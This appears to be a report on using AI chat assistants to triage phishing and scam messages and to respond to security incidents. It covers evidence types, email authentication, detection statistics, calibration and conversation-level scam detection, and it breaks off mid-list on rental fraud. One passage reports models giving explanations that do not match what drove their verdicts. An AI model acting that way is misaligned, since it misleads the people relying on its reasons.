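# Using general-purpose AI assistants for defensive security work: triage, incident response and the risk of over-reliance

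## The tasks, the people and the assistant

General-purpose AI assistants are chat programs that companies sell for any task, from planning a holiday to writing software. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. People now ask these assistants about their own security, such as whether an email is a fraud, how to get back into an account that a stranger controls, or what a warning from their employer's security software means. This work is defensive because the person asking wants to avoid an attack, stop one or repair the damage.

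Security staff divide defensive work into triage and incident response, a division that also suits people at home. Triage is the quick first sorting of messages or alerts as harmless, harmful or needing a closer look. Incident response begins once something has gone wrong, and covers finding out what an intruder did, stopping it, repairing the damage and recording what happened. In either case, the assistant usually produces words and a person acts on them, so the outcome depends on both the answer and what the person does with it.

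### Three ordinary cases

A woman expecting a parcel receives a text saying that a courier could not deliver it and that she must use a link to pay a £1.99 fee by tonight. She copies the text into an assistant and asks if it is a scam. It may be phishing, which means an email or text whose sender poses as someone trusted in order to obtain passwords, money or access. The small fee, the deadline and the link all suggest fraud, but couriers do send texts and sometimes collect charges. The safest next step is to open the courier's own app, which is an independent channel, meaning a way of reaching the organisation that comes from neither the suspicious message nor the assistant's memory. Dreazen (2025), in *Event Recap*, described a similar real exchange. Jack Stubbs, an investigator at OpenAI, received a text from a Cambodian number offering easy money for "simple tasks" and pasted it into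 ChatGPT, which pointed out the urgent language, the suspicious links and the requests for deposits.

In the second case, a man cannot log in to his email because somebody changed the password overnight and replaced his recovery phone number. This is an account takeover, in which an intruder gains control of someone's email, bank, social media or other account. He describes the situation instead of showing the assistant a message to judge. He needs steps in the right order, because his bank and his other accounts send password resets to the mailbox he has lost. An assistant can fail him by leaving out a step or giving him the wrong support number. In a Pew Research Center (2025) survey, 29% of US adults said someone had hacked one of their personal online accounts, and 24% said a scam email, text or call had led them to give away personal information.

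The third case takes place in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems and handles alerts. At 02:14, an analyst opens an alert, with several hundred more in the queue. An accountant's account has signed in from a country where the company has no staff, ten minutes after a sign-in from the accountant's home city. A thief may have the password, or the accountant may be using a privacy service that routes traffic through another country. The analyst pastes the alert into an assistant and asks what could explain it and what to check next. The analyst then has to close the alert, pass it to a colleague or disable the account.

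### How many people do this

Most of the public figures come from OpenAI. In autumn 2025 OpenAI's *Scam-Spotting and Stopping*, a company newsletter, put "scam checks" at around 15 million ChatGPT messages a month worldwide. It also quoted an estimate by Stubbs that three people use ChatGPT to protect themselves for every attempt by a scammer to misuse it. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), published within days, put the ratio more cautiously at "up to three times". These are the company's own estimates, and neither piece explains how OpenAI recognised a scam check or a scammer. The ratio is the weaker number. Scammers mostly ask for translations and routine messages that look like anyone else's, so OpenAI may well have undercounted scammers' use.

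Money Talks News' *OpenAI Launches Road Tour to Educate Older Americans on AI* (2026) cited a newer figure from an OpenAI report of September 2026, which estimated that 24.7 million people check possible scams with ChatGPT "on an average day". This is hard to reconcile with the same report's finding that about 3% of users aged 45 to 64, and 1.9% of those over 64, do so in a given week. OpenAI claims 1.2 billion weekly users, and 24.7 million is about 2% of that, which is roughly what the weekly shares would predict. For the daily figure to hold as well, more or less the same people would have to check a possible scam every day. "Day" may be a slip for "week". Even on the weekly reading, use would have grown at least sevenfold in a year, unless OpenAI changed its way of counting. The user total is also uncertain, since Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes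 that a person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once.

Survey estimates of how many people use AI for protection vary widely. A TrueDot poll of 1,034 US adults, published in OpenAI's newsletter, found that 36% had used AI to help spot a scam, compared with 16% of older adults. Trend Micro (2026), a security company, found that only one person in five had ever tried using AI for protection, and that fewer still trusted the result. The TrueDot figure looks high. According to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026), Pew found that 49% of US adults used chatbots in 2026, up from 33% two years before, so 36% would mean that nearly three-quarters of chatbot users had used AI to check for a scam. Perhaps some respondents were thinking of spam filters. The security company F-Secure measured intentions instead, and found that 37% of consumers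 would use AI to identify phishing emails or scam messages, as reported in Newnan CEO's *Consumers Don't Fully Trust AI* (2026).

Companies and charities most want to reach older people, partly because of how much money is lost to elder fraud. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Brings AI Scam Training to Older Americans* (2026) puts reported losses in the United States at $7.748 billion in 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI and AARP, a US organisation for people over 50, began workshops for 1,000 older adults in ten cities. OpenAI's *Helping older adults use AI in everyday life* describes them as practice in using ChatGPT for everyday matters, including possible scams. In Japan, INTERNET Watch's *怪しいメールやSMSが届いたら、ChatGPTに「これって詐欺？」と聞いてみよう* (2026) also suggests in its title that readers with a suspicious message ask ChatGPT "is this a scam?"

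OpenAI's counts cover only scam checks, so they leave out people who ask about a hijacked account. For SOCs, the closest figure comes from a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, in which 38% of employed US adults reported using chatbots for tasks at work. That figure does not separate security from other kinds of work.

### What reaches the assistant

The evidence people provide limits how good an assistant's verdict can be, and the amount they provide varies widely. OpenAI suggests pasting the message, uploading a screenshot or describing a phone call. Technical users can also supply the full source of an email or connect the assistant to outside tools and records.

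**Pasted text** preserves little besides the wording. It leaves out the sender's address or number unless the person copies it separately. It often leaves out link destinations too. For example, a button labelled "Track my parcel" pastes as those three words, without the web address. Logos, attachments and earlier messages in the thread are also lost. In the SOC case, an analyst who pastes one alert leaves out the accountant's other sign-ins that week, which might settle the question at once.

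**A screenshot** shows the assistant what the message looks like, including the logo, the layout and whatever sender name the phone displays. OpenAI shows one of its investigators uploading a picture of a text from supposed TikTok recruiters, which ChatGPT correctly identified as a scam. This is a single success that the company chose to publish, so it doesn't show how often the method works. A screenshot omits the address behind a button and everything below the edge of the screen. It often omits the sender's address too, because mail apps on phones commonly show only the display name. The assistant can also misread characters in the image, such as mistaking "rn" for "m", which may be the only difference between a lookalike name and the real one.

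**The full message source** is the raw form of an email, which many desktop mail programs offer under a menu item such as "show original". It contains the true link destinations, the encoded attachments and the headers, which are lines of delivery information that mail programs normally hide. It doesn't include anything outside the message, such as what the linked page asks for, when somebody registered the domain or whether the recipient ordered a parcel. Phones don't offer a comparable source for ordinary text messages, so the woman with the courier text cannot reach this level.

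**Live access** means that the assistant can look things up while it works. Consumers can get it through a connector, an add-on that lets an assistant query an outside service. Malwarebytes' *Scam-checking just got easier* (2026) and McAfee's *Now Available* announced two for ChatGPT. Plain web search is a weaker form of live access. In a SOC, live access may extend to the company's logs, so that the assistant can check whether the odd sign-in came from the accountant's usual laptop. The logs still have gaps, because systems fail to record some events and delete old records to save space, and an administrator may have denied the assistant access to a log it needs. No log shows that the accountant flew to Lisbon on Friday, so somebody has to phone and ask.

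IBTimes UK points out that ChatGPT cannot independently verify whether a message is genuine, but a human expert who saw only the pasted text could not either. A fair comparison has to give both the same material. If a study gives the expert the message's full source and the assistant only a paragraph of text, it mostly measures the difference in evidence.

### What email headers show

Email headers record the claimed sender, the reply address, the subject and the route, with one line from each server that handled the message. A sender can write anything in the From line and can forge the lines for the early part of the route. The trustworthy lines are those the recipient's own mail provider adds on arrival. They usually include the results of three checks on the sender (SPF, DKIM and DMARC).

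Under SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the owner of a domain, the part of an email address after the @ sign, publishes a list of the servers that may send mail for that domain. The receiving server checks whether the sending server is on the list. SPF uses the domain in a return address that servers use among themselves. Readers rarely see this address, and its domain can differ from the one in the From line.

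With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending side digitally signs the body and certain headers with a secret key, and the receiving server fetches the matching public key from the signing domain's public records. A valid signature shows that someone with that domain's key signed the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts since. Here too, the signing domain can differ from the one in the From line.

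A message passes DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) if it passes SPF or DKIM for a domain that matches the one in the From line, which the reader sees. The domain's owner also publishes a preference for whether receiving servers should deliver mail that fails, treat it as suspicious or refuse it.

A DMARC pass therefore shows only that the domain in the From line authorised the message, not who owns that domain or what they want. A fraudster can register a domain that resembles the courier's, set up all three checks in an afternoon and pass every time. Phishing from a colleague's hijacked mailbox also passes, as does mail from a free webmail account with the display name "Parcel Support". An assistant is therefore wrong to treat three passes as proof that a message is genuine. Failure is not conclusive either. Forwarding often breaks SPF, because the forwarding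 server is not on the original sender's list, and a mailing list that adds a footer breaks the DKIM signature. The results are most informative when the From line names the courier's real domain and DMARC fails, which is a fairly strong sign of forgery.

### Assistants and security agents

A security agent is an AI system built for one security task, such as investigating sign-in alerts. It can run tools, and some agents close cases without waiting for a person. It may use the same language model as a chat assistant, but it also has detailed instructions, a fixed format for its verdicts and access to logs, and its makers may have tuned all of this on thousands of past alerts.

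The distinction matters because much of the best evidence on alerts and investigations concerns agents. A good result for an agent that could search every log in the company shows what a model can do with ample evidence, but we can infer little from it about an analyst who pastes one alert into ChatGPT. A general-purpose assistant starts to resemble an agent when connectors give it access to a company's logs, so it helps to know what the system in each study could look up and who made the final decision.

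### Measuring mistakes

A false alarm is a harmless message or event that the assistant judges malicious. A miss is a malicious one that it judges harmless. Suppose an assistant sorts 1,000 messages, of which 100 are malicious, with these invented results:

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

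The assistant misses 10 malicious items and raises 45 false alarms. Recall, the share of malicious items that the assistant flags, is 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision, the share of flagged items that are malicious, is 90 out of 135, or 67%. The base rate, the share of examined items that are malicious, is 10%.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If *r* is recall, *b* the base rate and *f* the share of harmless items that the assistant wrongly flags (here 45 out of 900, or 5%), then:

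precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

An assistant's precision depends on the base rate, even when *r* and *f* stay the same. When half the items are malicious, precision is 95%. At a base rate of 1% it falls to 15%, so more than five of every six flags are false alarms, and at one in a thousand it is below 2%. People at home mostly paste messages that they already doubt, so their base rate is probably high, while the base rate in an alert queue can be very low. A test with equal numbers of phishing and ordinary emails can therefore make an assistant look far more precise than it would be in a SOC. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can also mislead. At a base rate of 1%, a program that calls everything harmless is 99% accurate even though it misses every malicious item.

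Real answers are also hard to count this way, because assistants often reply that a message "could be a scam" and recommend checking with the company. Researchers have to decide whether that counts as a flag. If it does, an assistant that gave the same warning about every message would have perfect recall but be useless as a filter.

Unlike these measures, which all describe the assistant, over-reliance describes the person. It means accepting an AI's wrong answer when the person could have noticed the error or checked. If the assistant calls the courier text genuine and the woman pays, although the courier's app on the same phone shows no fee due, she has over-relied. An analyst who accepts a wrong "harmless" verdict has not over-relied if the only log that contradicts it no longer exists, even though the assistant has missed an attack. Surveys of habits measure over-reliance only roughly.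 In F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026), 35.5% of users rarely or never check answers that sound confident, but this figure also covers unchecked answers that were right.

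## Judging a suspicious email or text

A person who pastes a single message into an assistant wants to know whether the message is safe to act on. Unless the assistant can look things up, it can rely only on the message, anything the person typed with it, and the patterns its model learned in training.

### From the message to a verdict

Phishing messages tend to have the same parts. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes four: an invented situation or identity, an action for the recipient to take, a cue that pushes the recipient to comply, and something that makes the action possible, usually a link. In the courier text, the failed delivery is the invented situation, paying £1.99 is the action, "by tonight" is the cue, and the link to the payment page makes the action possible.

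An assistant works through these parts one by one only if someone tells it to. Its language model splits the text into tokens (short runs of characters) and calculates how likely each possible next token of the reply is, given the message and the question. The model's training text included phishing emails, articles warning about them, and genuine notices from banks and couriers, so a small fee, a deadline and an unfamiliar link together make "scam" a likely word in the reply. Many newer models write out some reasoning first, and the verdict then depends on that reasoning too, but none of these steps checks facts outside the conversation.

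Some signs of fraud are much stronger than others. A request for a password, a login code or gift cards is strong evidence, because genuine companies rarely ask for these by message. A mismatch between the sender's claimed name and address is also informative, as is a link that includes a company's name only as a subdomain of somebody else's domain. Urgency is weaker evidence, since real bills have deadlines too. Spelling mistakes used to be a useful sign, but fraudsters can now have an AI model write the message, so correct spelling is little evidence that a message is genuine.

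Reminding a model of these cues may not help. Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, as part of a framework they call LLM-PEA. One of their prompts listed five warning signs: a manipulative tone, suspicious links or domains, requests for sensitive information, errors of grammar or style, and an unprofessional structure. Another only asked for a classification. On 200 emails, 20 of them phishing, the plain request did better, with an average F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) of 0.79 against 0.66. With the list, only 34% of the emails that Grok-3 flagged were phishing, compared with 71% without it, although Grok-3 also caught far more of the phishing with the list. Plenty of genuine mail is urgent, clumsy or badly laid out, so a list of warning signs may lead models to flag more of it. These figures are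 rough, because some of the published recall values could not come from one pass over 20 phishing emails. A recall of 87.5%, for example, would mean catching 17.5 of them.

Other researchers have withheld part of the message, which gives some idea of which parts are useful evidence. Ganiuly and Smaiyl (2025), in *Trustworthiness Calibration Framework for Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, replaced every link and email address with a placeholder. GPT-4 still classified 96.6% of emails correctly across five collections, so the wording alone was evidently enough for most of them. This accuracy may partly reflect the collections, since phishing and ordinary emails from different sources and years can differ in style for reasons unrelated to fraud.

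Malik, Ahmad and Khalid (2026), in *JEV vs. LLMs*, withheld the body of each email. They gave three models only the sender's address, the subject line, the length, an urgency score, a count of spelling errors, and whether the email had a link or an attachment. Of 1,500 emails, about half of them phishing, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite classified 76.2% correctly, Nemotron 3 Ultra 78.9% and Llama 4 Maverick 72.8%. Most of the errors were false alarms. The published scores imply that Gemini wrongly flagged about 39% of the legitimate emails. A specialised decision model, Jev 1.13, reached only 79.7% on the same fields, which suggests that the limited information held all four systems back. Wrong labels may also have lowered the scores, since the emails came from a dataset that an individual uploaded to a data-sharing site without explaining how they had labelled it.

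Even the complete message leaves out context that can show whether it is genuine. The same invoice for roof repairs could be routine for somebody whose roofer finished last week and alarming for somebody who rents a flat. The assistant doesn't know which of them is asking unless the person mentions it or the assistant asks. It also doesn't know how the supposed sender usually writes or whether the recipient has an account with the company.

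### How experts read a message

Security professionals start with this kind of context. For *How Experts Detect Phishing Scam Emails* (2020), Rick Wash interviewed 21 IT experts about phishing emails they had recognised in their own inboxes. The experts first took each email at face value and tried to work out what they were being asked to do and how it fitted into their lives. Along the way, they noticed small things that seemed off. These discrepancies built up until some feature, usually a link and a request to use it, reminded them that the email might be phishing. They became suspicious only at that point, and then looked for technical details that could settle the question before deleting or reporting the email.

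The familiar advice to inspect the sender's address and hover over links therefore describes the middle of the process. Jisc's *how to become an expert phish spotter* (2020) points out that experts use those checks only after something unusual has made them look carefully. They rightly judge most of their mail harmless by instinct.

In Piedmont Exedra's *How to trust your instincts to foil cyber attacks* (2021), Wash gives examples of the discrepancies. Experts noticed typos in a professional email, but also the lack of typos in an email from a busy executive. A bank's email included account details, when the bank would normally just say that a message was waiting on its site. A colleague emailed about something they would normally have raised in person first. The executive's email is the most telling example, because clean spelling is mildly reassuring if you have only the message, but a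 warning if you know that this person never proofreads.

People without technical training have this kind of knowledge too. *Knowledge and Capabilities that Non-Expert Users Bring to Phishing Detection* (Wash, Nthala and Rader, 2021) reports a survey of 297 people in the United States, each asked about one suspicious email they remembered. In 95% of cases the email was unexpected, which the researchers describe as something only the recipient knows. The requested action stood out to 76% of respondents, links to 44% and mistakes or poor quality to 41%. One respondent recognised a fake at once because the sender posed as a company that pays the respondent's business but is never paid by it, a fact that no analysis of the text would have revealed.

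The respondents also investigated differently from the experts. About a third (36%) looked more closely at the sender's address, but only 12% examined a link, and more than a third of those did so by clicking on it. Eighteen percent asked somebody else for an opinion, 9% went to the supposed sender's website and 6% telephoned. Nthala and Wash, in *How Non-Experts Try to Detect Phishing Scam Emails*, likewise found that people without expertise rely on those they know. Presumably people now ask an assistant some of the questions they used to ask a knowledgeable relative.

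We can't tell from the interviews or the survey how often people are right. Wash asked the experts only about successes, and the survey covered emails that people had already found suspicious, with no independent check on whether they were phishing. Respondents rated their confidence in their decisions at 8.9 out of 10 on average, but we don't know how much of that confidence was justified. These studies therefore provide no expert accuracy rate to compare with an assistant's.

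Wash found that ordinary people were good at noticing oddities in a message and good at investigating once they thought of phishing, but they struggled to remember that phishing might explain the oddities. Somebody who asks an assistant whether a message is a scam has already made that connection. An assistant that waits for a question cannot help the people who never think to ask, and they are the ones who most need help.

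### Detection rates

*AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested six current models on phishing emails from older public collections, most of them dating from the 2000s: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok-4.20, Qwen3.7-Plus and Kimi-K2.5. Each model acted as an inbox assistant and chose what to do with the email. All six handled every phishing email safely and complied with none of the malicious requests. The standard was fairly generous, since a model could pass by archiving or ignoring the email without identifying it as phishing. The emails have also been public for so long that they may have been in the models' training data. The result does not extend to messages that an attacker has adapted to the model.

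Hasan and colleagues tested AI models on 1,000 phishing and 1,000 safe emails from a labelled collection published in 2023. GPT-4o classified 95% of them correctly, Claude Sonnet 4 94% and Grok-3 88%. They then drew a smaller sample with a more realistic mix of safe and phishing emails and translated it into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. After they removed unusable emails, 170 safe and 9 phishing emails remained in each language.

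| Model | Accuracy, English | Recall, English | False alarms, English | False alarms, Bangla | False alarms, Chinese | False alarms, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.2% | 88.9% | 2.4% | 30.6% | 17.1% | 24.7% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% | 88.9% | 10.0% | 12.9% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Grok-3 | 77.1% | 100% | 24.1% | 44.1% | 44.7% | 41.2% |

So little of the sample was phishing that a program labelling every English email harmless would have been 95.0% accurate, beating both GPT-4o and Grok-3. The recall figures are also based on very few emails, as 88.9% is eight out of nine. The 95% confidence interval for that result runs from about 52% to almost 100%, so Claude Sonnet 4 might miss almost no phishing or nearly half of it.

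The false-alarm rates are more reliable, and the gap between languages is too large to be chance. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 4 of the 170 safe emails in English and 52 of the same emails in Bangla. It caught all nine phishing emails in each of the three languages other than English, so it was flagging more emails overall rather than missing more phishing. GPT-4o did worse than Claude in English, but its results varied much less across languages.

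The translation itself may explain the difference. The researchers made the other versions by prompting for translations of English emails, and a translated American office memo may read oddly to a model that treats odd phrasing as a warning sign. Emails that Bangla speakers wrote to each other might produce fewer false alarms. They might also produce more misses, because real phishing in Bangla would refer to local banks and payment services that may appear less often in the training text. All three models are now old, and the gap may have narrowed.

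Recent results for text messages vary considerably. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) includes a test of SmishX, a text-message detector that runs on a general language model. Using ChatGPT-5.4, SmishX caught 92.6% of phishing texts and correctly cleared 97.9% of legitimate ones. In *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), Lu, Butler and their colleagues report a much worse result for GPT-5, an earlier model in the same family. They collected 175,430 scam exchanges posted on Reddit between 2020 and 2025 and prompted several models as an ordinary user might. GPT-5 judged 18.8% of the scam messages harmless.

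The set-up probably explains part of the difference, since SmishX is a purpose-built system and the Reddit test used a plain question. The messages also differ. About half of the Reddit messages are scams that aim for a reply, including the "wrong number" opener, a friendly text from a stranger that seems meant for somebody else. All the models misjudged this type most often. Such a text may have no link, request or deadline, so it contains only one of the four parts that Chen and colleagues describe, the invented situation. A person who saw only that first text would have trouble too. The researchers also used software to extract the text from screenshots, and it was only a little over 85% accurate when they checked samples against the original images, so garbled input may explain some of the misses.

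In the Reddit test, neither the newest nor the most specialised model did best. Llama 3.3, which is older than GPT-5, missed 6.9% of the scams and raised false alarms on only 0.5% of harmless messages. Mistral Fraud, whose name suggests it is a specialist, wrongly flagged 60.2% of harmless messages. A user can't infer from a model's general reputation how well it will judge suspicious messages.

Small differences between systems mean even less, because the people who prepare such tests disagree about the right answers. The researchers who tested SmishX rechecked its dataset and ended up with 287 phishing messages, 28 of which had originally carried another label. They also found that their detector had flagged some legitimate texts that it would have passed with more context. One was a prank that nobody could have recognised from the message alone.

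### How far to trust each verdict

Precision and the chance that a "safe" verdict is wrong both depend on the base rate of malicious messages. As an example, Claude Sonnet 4's English results, with recall of 88.9% and a false-alarm rate of 2.4%, can be applied to 1,000 messages from each of two sources. In the first, 1% of messages are malicious, as might be the case for all the mail that reaches an inbox. In the second, half are malicious, as may be true of the doubtful messages people paste into an assistant.

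| | 1% malicious | 50% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious messages caught | 9 | 444 |
| Malicious messages missed | 1 | 56 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 24 | 12 |
| Harmless messages cleared | 966 | 488 |
| Chance that "malicious" is right | 27% | 97% |
| Chance that "safe" is wrong | 0.1% | 10% |

The last row comes from a companion to the precision formula. With *r* for recall, *b* for the base rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate:

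chance that "safe" is wrong = *b*(1 − *r*) / (*b*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*))

So which of the assistant's answers most needs checking depends on the setting. When it scans all incoming mail, its all-clear is almost always right, but nearly three-quarters of its warnings are false. When a worried person asks about one strange text, its warnings are generally reliable, but one reassurance in ten is wrong. Those wrong reassurances are a problem because they lead people to pay the fee or type in the password.

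The 10% is very uncertain because it depends on those nine phishing emails. If true recall were 52%, the bottom of the confidence interval, a "safe" verdict in the half-malicious mix would be wrong about a third of the time. If recall were close to 100%, the verdict would almost never be wrong. In Bangla, the problem is false alarms, which occur at a rate of 30.6%. If 10 of every 1,000 messages were malicious, the assistant would flag about 303 harmless messages to catch those 10.

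The calculation also assumes that recall and the false-alarm rate are the same for both mixes, and they may well not be. People delete the crudest frauds and act on obviously genuine messages without asking anybody. They paste the messages in between into an assistant, and those are probably harder to judge, whether they are fraudulent or genuine. One respondent surveyed by Wash and colleagues grew suspicious of a fraud alert with an unfamiliar phone number and rang the company on a number they knew. The alert was genuine, just badly written.

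*FraudSMSWalker* (2026) offers some support for this worry. Its 699 cases each pair a text message with the content of a web page, and many of the harmless ones involve a login, payment or identity check that the company requires. Models raised many false alarms on these legitimate steps. False-alarm rates can also differ between samples of ordinary email. In the 200-email test with the list of warning signs, Claude Sonnet 4's published scores imply a rate of about 5%, double its rate in the English part of the language test. However, someone asking about a single message can add context that the models in these tests were not given, such as that they are expecting a parcel.

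### Stated confidence and stated reasons

An assistant may attach a figure to its verdict, such as "95% likely to be phishing". The figure is useful only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the messages it describes in this way really are phishing. Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting messages into groups with similar stated probabilities and calculating the expected calibration error (ECE):

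ECE = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |*p* − *y*|

For each group, *n* is the number of messages, *p* is the average stated probability of phishing and *y* is the share that were phishing. *N* is the total number of messages. An ECE of 0.20 means the stated probabilities were off by 20 percentage points on average.

When Malik and colleagues asked their three models for a confidence figure with each verdict, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.16 for Nemotron 3 Ultra, 0.18 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 0.22 for Llama 4 Maverick. They also calculated the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 for phishing, 0 for legitimate). Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.23, only slightly better than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering "50%" every time.

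Ganiuly and Smaiyl report far lower errors of 0.030 for GPT-4 and 0.034 for Llama-3-8B. However, they first corrected the confidence scores with temperature scaling, which uses a set of labelled emails to find a single number that makes all the scores more or less extreme. A company that runs an email filter can do this, but a person in a chat window has no labelled emails and sees the uncorrected scores. The inputs in the two studies also differed greatly, since GPT-4 saw the body of each email and the models that Malik and colleagues tested did not.

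That second difference fits a wider pattern. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of 11 models on a range of reasoning tasks, found that stated confidence exceeded accuracy on average. Overconfidence was greatest on hard tests, while on easy ones the models were underconfident. If the same holds for phishing, a model's "95% sure" is least reliable on the ambiguous messages that people are most likely to ask about.

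Verdicts can also change with the wording of the message. When Ganiuly and Smaiyl swapped in synonyms and altered punctuation, keeping the meaning close to the original, GPT-4 gave the same verdict on 91% of emails, and on 84% for the most heavily reworded versions. If two versions of essentially the same email get different verdicts, at least one verdict is wrong, however confidently it was stated.

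Besides a verdict, assistants nearly always give reasons, and it is tempting to treat a good explanation as a sign of a good judgement. Kuikel, Piplai and Aggarwal (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability*, tested whether the two go together. They hid different combinations of words in an email and recorded how the probability of the model's verdict changed. For each word *j*, they averaged

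*P*(visible words plus *j*) − *P*(visible words without *j*)

over many random combinations, which gave an estimate of how much that word contributed to the verdict. They estimated the contribution of each word to the explanation as well, and then compared the two sets of contributions. A score of 1 means that the same words influenced both in the same proportions, and a score near 0 means that the two had little in common.

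In a test on 20 phishing and 20 legitimate emails, two small Llama models scored about 0.96 for the phishing emails, meaning that their explanations drew on much the same words as their verdicts, but they caught only 40% and 30% of the phishing. Wizard 7B, another small model, scored 0.12 and caught 80%. The sample is tiny and the models are well behind those in today's assistants, but neither limitation affects the logical point that a model can accurately explain how it reached a wrong verdict, or reach a correct one and give reasons that had little to do with it.

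Larger models seem to explain their answers somewhat better. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes a test in which other models used an explanation to predict how the original model would answer a changed version of the question. The explanation led every predictor to the wrong answer in about 7% of cases for leading models and about 15% for two small ones. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting four men die by doing nothing and killing four women by acting. It chose to do nothing, on the stated principle of not acting when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to act. None of the questions concerned phishing, so the 7% figure is at best a rough guide to how often an assistant's reasons for calling a text a scam would mislead.

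*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, is more sceptical, arguing that a wrong answer can come with a coherent justification that misleads the reader. It also cites evidence that asking for an explanation can change the answer, sometimes for the worse. Hasan and colleagues told their models to return only a label, so the detection rates above may not hold for someone at home, who almost always gets a verdict with reasons.

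The assistant's reasons are still useful if the person checks them. If the assistant says the sender's domain does not belong to the courier, someone expecting a parcel can compare it with the domain in an old order confirmation. That check is useful whether or not the domain was the real basis for the assistant's verdict. A remark that the message "feels manipulative" can't be checked this way.

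## Recognising a scam that unfolds over a conversation

Romance, investment, rental and job scams can run for weeks without a single message that looks fraudulent on its own. For example, a man asks a woman about her day, sends a picture of his lunch and mentions that his investments are doing well. An assistant that sees only one of these messages has no good reason to call it a scam. The evidence builds up as he finds excuses not to meet, contradicts something he said a month ago and eventually brings up money.

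*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes this pattern in romance-baiting, also called pig butchering. Fraudsters contact large numbers of strangers, spend weeks or months winning the trust of those who reply, and then steer them to a fake cryptocurrency platform. These long conversations take little effort from the people who run the schemes. For *Four days to make victims fall in love*, Kinetz (2026) interviewed a man trafficked to a scam centre in Myanmar. Using software built on American AI models, he chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift, under orders to make each of them fall in love within four days.

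Messages like his contain few signs of a scam for a detector to find. In *Scam Shield* (2025), a system that combined the votes of several models consistently recognised scams that mentioned offers or payments, but caught only 73% of romance scams, which rely more on emotion.

### How much of the conversation to show

*An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* measures how much the rest of the conversation helps. The researchers used 83 real romance frauds, with a median length of 469 messages, and a collection of shorter conversations. The collection had 128 scams of eight types, 18 of them written by ChatGPT, and 150 harmless conversations. The same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, judged different amounts of each conversation.

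| What the model judged | Mixed scams caught | Long romance frauds caught |
|---|---|---|
| Single messages | 25.0% | 7.1% |
| The last six messages | 60.9% | 48.2% |
| The whole conversation | 96.9% | 97.6% |

The single-message figures are probably too pessimistic, because that detector seems to look closely at a message only if it has a link, phone number or email address. The gap between six messages and the whole conversation is more useful, since someone with 469 messages on their phone is likely to paste only the last few. Pasting more helps, and the model caught 82.0% of the mixed scams when given the last 16 messages.

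Given the whole conversation, the model wrongly flagged only 1.3% of the harmless ones, but most of the harmless conversations were everyday dialogues that looked nothing like a scam. The researchers also wrote 76 harmless conversations that began the way scams do and tested their own detector on them. It flagged five, including two of the ten that began with a wrong number. None of the 76 was a genuine online courtship, so we don't know how often the detector would wrongly flag one.

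Ordinary people find these judgements hard too. When 100 volunteers judged 12 conversations without help, they identified the scams 73.5% of the time and the harmless conversations only 49.5% of the time, counting "not sure" as wrong. They saw far fewer conversations than the model did and were not fraud investigators, so this is only a rough comparison with the model and doesn't show how well experts would do.

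Recognising a scam is easier than judging how far it has progressed. *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 152 isolated snippets from romance scams. The model correctly classified only 8 of the 28 that described a first request for money, and labelled the other 20 as repeat requests. It still recognised a scam in progress, so a user would have received a warning, but someone who has already paid needs different advice from someone who hasn't.

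*PreScam* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could detect that a request for money was close. The researchers reconstructed 11,573 scam conversations from victims' reports and had models score the risk after each turn. Their main measure, AUC, is the chance that a turn near the request gets a higher score than an earlier turn, so guessing would give 50%. A simple program given only the number of turns so far reached 77.6%. Four general models, including GPT-4o-mini and Grok-4.1-fast, scored between 63.3% and 69.9%. The simple program had an advantage because it was trained on other conversations from the same collection. Even so, an assistant's assessment that there is no danger yet deserves little trust.

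### Four ways a rental can go wrong

A renter often has to deal with a stranger, send documents and pay before moving in, even when the landlord is honest. *Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify what was wrong in a rental conversation, and whether they would warn the renter. The paper treated a rental as a "trust chain", a set of claims that must all be true before it is safe to proceed.

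In one of their invented cases, a renter is applying for Unit 4B, a studio in Willow Hall, which a company called Northwood Residential manages. Maya Chen asks the renter to upload some documents and pay an application fee. The model can also see official records, including Northwood's staff directory, the team responsible for the unit and the registered payment site. In the honest version, everything matches. Each fraudulent version breaks the chain at one point:

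- Who the contact is: the person is an impostor or has no authority to act for the landlord. Here, "Maya Chen" writes from an address that the records don't connect to Northwood.
- Whether the contact controls the property: the person may be genuine but has no say over this particular home. Chen does work for Northwood, but the records assign Unit 4B to a different team.
- Whether the proof suffices: nothing contradicts the contact, but the evidence doesn't justify the next step. Chen says that Northwood has given final approval, while the records show only a preliminary review and say that the stage for documents and fees has not opened.
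- Where the money goes: Chen, the unit and the approval are all in order, but she sends the renter to an outside screening site instead of the registered one.

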